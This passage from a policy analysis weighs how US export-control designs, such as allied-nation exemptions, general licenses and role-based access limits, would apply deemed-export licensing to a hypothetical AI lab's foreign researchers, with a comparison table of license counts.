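BIS could exempt only nationals of the 18 allies listed in the AI Diffusion Rule. India isn't on that list, so the lab would need nine licenses for its Indian and Chinese researchers and none for its three British and French researchers. The 2024 rule instead exempts everyone who isn't from a D:1 or D:5 country. If BIS used that test, the lab would need only five licenses, all for its Chinese researchers.

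The 2024 rule also includes an exception for shipments to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The exception rewards allies for cooperating and makes sense for machines, because an ally with the same controls will block their re-export to China. It works less well for knowledge. The 2007 panel reported that the United States was the only member of the international export control regimes that licensed deemed exports. Other countries relied mostly on visas, intelligence and trade secret law. If that is still broadly true, a French researcher who went home could explain the method to a Chinese colleague in Paris without a French license. She would still need a US license, but the United States could enforce that requirement only if investigators learned of the conversation.

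An exemption for nationals of allied countries would be easy for BIS to run and would remove much of allied governments' objection. It would also spare researchers from filing applications that BIS would almost certainly approve, so the government would lose little by not reviewing them.

But the exemption depends on trust in a person's government, so it is useless for Chinese citizens, the people labs would most need it for. It also doesn't help BIS distinguish one Chinese applicant from another. If BIS presumes denial for all five members of the hypothetical team, the lab loses their later work on the method, including the work of those who pose no risk. If BIS approves all five, as its record might suggest, the license adds a delay and requires each of them to promise to keep the method secret.

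### The team under each design

The table compares how the designs apply to the 40 people. "Kept out" means kept from later versions of the method, because everyone on the team already knows the current one.

| Design | Licenses now | Kept out | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide licensing | 12 | All 12 until BIS decides | No limits on the 28 exempt people |
| General license, chip terms | 0 | Nobody now; later Chinese hires need licenses | No review of existing staff |
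| General license, quantum terms | 0 | Nobody | Reports arrive up to 13 months late |
| Trusted employer, 2008 terms | 1 | One, until BIS decides | Only list checks for the other 11 |
| Control by role, worldwide | 4 | 25 by role, plus 4 until BIS decides | Depends on the lab keeping the group small |
| Exemption for 18 allies | 9 | Nine until BIS decides | No review of allied citizens |
| Exemption outside D:1 and D:5 | 5 | Five until BIS decides | No review of anyone else |

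The general license requires the fewest individual licenses, zero, because it allows access without a prior government decision. The role-based control requires four, but it is the only design that limits what citizens and green card holders learn. For a government worried about leaks in general, that limit is probably worth the four licenses.

The designs can also be combined. If the lab confined the method to 15 people and BIS exempted nationals of countries outside groups D:1 and D:5, only the two Chinese researchers among the 15 would need licenses. BIS could then cover those two with a general license that has reporting requirements like those for quantum technology, and the lab would need no individual licenses. The government would have records on both researchers, and the lab could vet all 15 people.

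Supporters of licensing would object that this lets Chinese citizens work on a sensitive method before the government has reviewed them. BIS does lose the chance to refuse access in advance, but the quantum reports give it the same personal information to review as a license application, which weakens the objection. BIS could also shorten the delay by requiring that information within 30 days of a person's first access, the deadline it already sets for reporting departures.

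Thirty days is still too long for a method that someone can learn in an afternoon. BIS would have to decide before a new hire gets access to it. If BIS wanted to keep any Chinese researchers on the work, it would also have to judge them case by case instead of presuming denial.
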